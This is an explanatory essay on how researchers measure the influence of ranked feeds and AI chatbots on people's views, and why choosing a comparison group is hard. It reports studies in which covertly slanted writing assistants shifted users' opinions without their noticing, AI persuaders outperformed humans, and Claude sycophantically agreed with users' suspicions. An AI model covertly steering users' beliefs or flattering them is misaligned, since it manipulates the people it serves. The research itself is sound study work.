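In all the experiments on individual users, the rest of the platform carried on as before, so the trials measure what happens to a person who loses the ranking while others keep it. People with chronological feeds still read posts by people with ranked ones, and writers can see which posts spread. On X, posts in ranked feeds averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 for those in chronological feeds, so anyone who wants readers has a reason to write what the ranking promotes. If every user had a chronological feed, that reason would weaken, and politicians and newspapers might post different things. Chatbot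 trials have a similar problem when participants talk to people who use chatbots.

Removing a feed from everyone could have a larger or smaller effect than removing it from one person. Allcott and colleagues warn that getting rid of Facebook altogether could change how people find information and what news organisations cover. But if most of Maya's friends left an app with her, she might lose less than if she left alone.

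*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates the effects of a chronological feed on a whole network. It reports a consistent fall in the structural segregation of the debate, and contrasts this with the absence of an effect on individuals' affective polarisation in the X experiment. Both findings can hold, because a debate can become less divided into separate camps while each participant's feelings about the other party stay the same. The chronological feed also had an estimated positive effect on engagement in about a third of the months studied, whereas it lowered engagement for Facebook and Instagram users in 2020. Because nobody has switched the whole network over, these estimates depend on assumptions about how people would behave, as the simulated recommenders did.

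The trials were also short, lasting between a week and three months. If Maya's 25-point change built up at half a point a week, it would amount to only 3.5 points in a seven-week trial, which would not be statistically significant with a margin of error of 4 points. Extrapolating from a short trial is unreliable, because some effects fade or level off. Measuring long-term effects requires longer trials, but more participants drop out or return to their usual feed as a trial goes on. Even in the seven-week trial on X, only about 85% said they had mostly or always kept to the feed they were given.

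### What the outcomes say about preferences

Many of the outcomes these experiments measure, such as knowledge of news events and time spent on an app, are not preferences. People who scroll less through a chronological feed may want the same things as before but find fewer of them there.

The index of political polarisation in the 2018 experiment also included a question on how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook directly changes how people answer this question, whether or not it changes their opinions.

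Policy priorities and votes are closer to preferences, because people have to put one thing ahead of another. The ratings behind affective polarisation are too, because they compare feelings about two parties. Following an account is also a choice, but people can only follow accounts they have come across. When X's ranking introduced people to conservative activists, some may have found accounts they would have followed years earlier had they known about them, while others may have acquired a new taste. The list of followed accounts would look the same in both cases, but only the second is an induced shift in preferences.

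None of the experiments on X or Meta's platforms reports asking participants whether they were glad their views had changed. So the results don't show whether a participant thinks the ranked feed taught her something or would feel tricked if she learned how it worked.

To separate tastes from what a feed offers, researchers have to give both groups the same choices afterwards, as with Maya's hundred pairs of clips. The 2020 deactivation experiment came close to doing this by accident, because everyone could use the platforms again on the same terms once the payments ended. Over the following weeks, people who had spent six weeks away from Facebook used it 23% less than the comparison group, and those who had spent six weeks away from Instagram used it 15% less. Both groups also had slightly less trust in political information on the platform they had left.

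Part of the drop may come from a broken habit, and the ranking may have shown returning users less appealing posts because it had no recent clicks from them. But the drop is still some of the best evidence in these experiments of a lasting change in what people choose, and removing the app caused that change. Because leaving a platform also changes people, those who have just left are an imperfect stand-in for those who never joined.

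## Chatbot trials and the disappearing no-AI group

A platform can turn off a feed's ranking and still show posts. A chatbot has no such plainer form, so researchers must decide what the comparison group will do instead. Some have those participants work alone, while others give them a person to talk to or a different version of the chatbot. The same chatbot can appear to influence people strongly or hardly at all, depending on that choice.

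### Writing with no assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without AI. The others had an assistant that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, with a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

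In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, against 45% of those with the optimistic assistant. Across the full answer scale, the optimistic assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD and the pessimistic one by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Without the control group, the researchers would have known only that the two assisted groups ended about 0.41 SD apart, not whether both assistants had moved people or only one had.

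No group had a balanced assistant, so the experiment doesn't directly separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having any assistant. The figures give a rough answer. Suppose that having an assistant moves everyone by $a$, and that its slant adds or subtracts $b$. Then

$$a + b = 0.22, \qquad a - b = -0.19$$

which gives $a = 0.015$ and $b = 0.205$. If the two slants were equally strong, nearly all the influence came from the slant.

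Asking people what they used to think would have been a poor substitute for the control group. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, in case people felt bound by their answers. At the end, they asked participants to recall what they had believed earlier, and the assistants had shifted those recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Measuring each person's change from the opinion they remembered would therefore have missed part of the effect.

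Asking people whether the assistant had influenced them would have been no better. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and only about 20% thought it had affected their argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which analyses 1,291 sessions of writing with AI and interviews with 19 writers, suggests why. People often read a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on it while feeling fully in control. In such sessions, they never formed the argument they would have made without AI.

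The finding has held up with later tools. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports a shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers also showed some people the assistant's suggestions as ordinary text, and their views shifted less. This second baseline keeps the arguments and removes only the act of writing with them, so the comparison shows that the writing itself adds to the shift.

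Another design gives each writer her own baseline by recording what she writes without help. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote unaided first and then could edit an AI version, which they did only 23% of the time. The design works well for a text but less well for an opinion, because writing the first draft may settle what the writer thinks, which is the effect Jakesch and colleagues were trying to avoid.

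### A human persuader instead

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. They were not told whether the persuader was human. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen online workers to elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters got paid preparation time and cash for doing well.

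The study's control group received no persuasion, but its members still chatted with an AI, ChatGPT-4o, about something non-political.

| What the AI persuader is compared with | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A neutral chat with ChatGPT-4o | 12.9 |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| The best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 4.1 |
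| AI held to human message length and typing speed | 4.2 |

The first figure is the debaters' effect of 8.3 plus the AI's lead over them, and the last two come from a second experiment on the same topics. The first row measures the effect of being persuaded at all, and the rows on humans show what changes when software replaces a person. The last row isolates the effect of the AI's speed. The AI wrote 294 words a message when unconstrained, compared with the debaters' 54, and it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down.

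Which row matters in practice depends on what the AI conversation replaces. Suppose a campaign's chatbot holds 1,000 conversations. In 600 of them it replaces a volunteer who would have been about as persuasive as a random online worker, and in the other 400 it reaches people whom nobody would have contacted. The average effect of using the chatbot is then 0.6 × 8.2 + 0.4 × 12.9, or about 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion. Until they do, we can't read any of the rows as the effect of AI persuasion on the public.

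The choice of control group also affects how impressive a result sounds. In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6, so AI was "more than 3x more effective". That ratio would change with a different control group, but the 14.7-pence gap between AI and the fundraisers would not. The gap is also more reliable, because the confidence interval for the fundraisers' effect, which the ratio divides by, ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

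In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the researchers followed up with the participants. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. One conversation of about 15 minutes had left a small effect. The study can't show what repeated conversations would do, and people who use a chatbot every day have many.

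### Three versions of ChatGPT

The trial closest to daily use had no group without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They call the text and open-ended conditions the "control".

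Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so in effect it used a starting-state baseline. Fang and colleagues warn that both changes could therefore be due to something else, such as holidays or the season.

Random assignment does support comparisons between the versions. At equal daily use, people assigned either voice version ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people assigned text. But the trial doesn't show whether the text version made people lonelier, in which case the voices may only have done less harm, or helped them, in which case the voices helped more.

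Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. A bad month might have led some people to talk to ChatGPT more, which would produce the same pattern.

Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so the baseline included any dependence that had already formed.

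Other researchers also compare one AI with another. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes two studies, with 200 and 198 participants, of AI personas that differ in how much they flatter the user. This is a sensible way to choose between personas, but it doesn't show what a person would have thought if they had discussed the topic with a friend or not discussed it at all.

### A million and a half conversations and no comparison

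Company logs are far larger than any trial and show people using chatbots for their own purposes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to rate whether 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The conversations came from one week in December 2025.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already suspected. At a hundred million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues calculate, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. A company can use these findings without a baseline to see where to look and roughly how often something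 troubling happens.

The logs contain only the conversations people had with the chatbot, so they can't show how many of those 76,000 people would have heard the same thing elsewhere. Without the chatbot, a man who believes his colleagues are spying on him might find a forum that agrees with him, or a brother might talk him out of it.

Sharma and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining disempowerment in terms of the person's own values instead of a life without AI. A person's value judgement counts as distorted if it is not true to what she cares about. But a transcript seldom shows what she cares about, so they mostly measure the potential for distortion. They count distortion as having happened only when the conversation contains signs of it, such as regret.

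Regret is interesting evidence because the user herself describes what she would otherwise have done. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. A trial can't provide this kind of testimony about an individual. But the evidence is very incomplete, because the researchers could see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation, and most users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them. Users gave conversations of that kind a thumbs-up more often than average, so ratings were high in some of the cases where the influence was most complete.

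The absence of a comparison group matters most for trends. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause. A holdout group on the old model would have let them separate the effect of the new models from other causes.

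### Who could still be in a no-AI group

Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI, but such people are becoming harder to find. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Before the trial by Fang and colleagues began, 47% of its participants were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. A no-chatbot group drawn from the same people would have consisted largely of users asked to stop using it. Like the people paid to leave Facebook, they would still have had the tastes and habits they picked up as users.

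Some people refuse to give up AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this when it tried to repeat an experiment on experienced software developers. In the first version, in early 2025, it randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and tasks took 19% longer with it. The second, from August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

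The estimated speed-up was 18% for developers from the first study and 4% for new recruits, and both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. An invented example shows why. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other 40, for an average saving of 23%. If she keeps those 40 out of the experiment because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the experiment will show a saving of only 5%, even if the remaining tasks are properly randomized.

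METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. It has thought about assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, but expects that even more people would refuse to take part.

Developers' refusal to work without AI reflects a preference, though their working speed does not. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If using AI taught developers to dislike working without it, a study of preference change would want to measure that shift, but the refusals remove the people most affected from the sample.

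AI may also affect the remaining non-users. Jakesch and colleagues point out that an assistant's slant passes into its users' writing, which other people then read. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that people bring chatbots into public political arguments. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, examined recordings of academic talks and podcasts. They found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release, so even people who have never used a chatbot now hear them more often. Some of the speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and a change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in values.

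This is spillover, and it makes a trial understate the total effect. Suppose talking to a chatbot about politics would raise Maya's score on the hundred pairs of clips by 20 points, and having friends who do so would raise it by 8 even if she never used one. A trial comparing users with non-users would measure an effect of 12 points. As more people use chatbots and the spillover grows from 8 points towards 20, the measured effect shrinks towards zero, even though everyone has changed.

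### Simulating the missing person

If real people without AI are scarce, a researcher might try to simulate them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, matched the person's own about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The study's headline figure of 85% is the first rate divided by the second.

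Later tests were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) built simulated versions of people from extensive survey data and compared them with the real people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's do. Detailed information about each person helped to predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to help predict their exact answers. Twins can match people closely on a standard survey partly because most people answer some questions alike. Estimating Maya's own baseline requires predicting how she differs from other people, which the twins did poorly.

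The simulation's error is also too large to detect small changes in Maya's answers. Suppose a year of chatbot use changed 5 in 100 of them. A simulation that gets 31 in 100 wrong could not identify those 5, and Maya herself would change about 19 in 100 within two weeks.

More accurate simulations wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that researchers score them against what people say now, and many of those people use chatbots. If AI has altered Maya's views, a simulation that reproduces the altered views scores higher than one that reproduces the views she would otherwise have had. Her interview has the same problem, because she gives it after any such change. Recent training text is also affected by AI, since it includes text that people wrote with AI and text that AI wrote alone.

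A model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release would avoid the last of these faults. Combined with an interview Maya gave in 2021, it might give a fair idea of what she thought then. Its training text would not cover the elections, films and arguments since, so it couldn't predict what she would think of them now. Adding later news would bring in reporting and debate that AI had helped to shape. Researchers could check the model's forecasts only against people whom AI had not reached, and if they had enough of those people, they could study them directly instead of using the model.

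### Is another assistant the right comparison?

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a no-AI group. Nobody measures the effect of a newspaper against a world without printing. Once AI is ordinary, people choose between assistants, or between an assistant and a search engine, and studies should compare those options. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared conversational AI with people's own internet searches and found that both increased political knowledge equally. That is more useful to a voter than a comparison with people who looked nothing up. Maya would not be a purer version of herself without AI either, because other people would have shaped her wants instead, as Hayek said they shape wants in general.

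Many decisions don't require a no-AI group. For example, a developer choosing between two personas only needs to know which flatters less. Researchers can also measure the effect of an assistant's slant without a no-AI group if they include assistants that lean in opposite directions. Using only their two assistant groups, Jakesch and colleagues could have halved the 0.41 SD gap to get an effect of 0.205 SD, but only by assuming that the two assistants had equally strong effects.

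The comparison fails when the assistants share a slant, just as comparing Maya's feed with a rival app made her feed look almost harmless. Models trained on similar text by similar methods could plausibly lean the same way on many questions.

Comparing each new version with the last has the same weakness over time. Suppose each release moves its users' views half a point further than the one before. Each test would show only a half-point difference, which is easy to dismiss as noise, but after ten releases users' views would have moved five points. A company could detect this by keeping a holdout group on one old model, whose own slant would stay constant.
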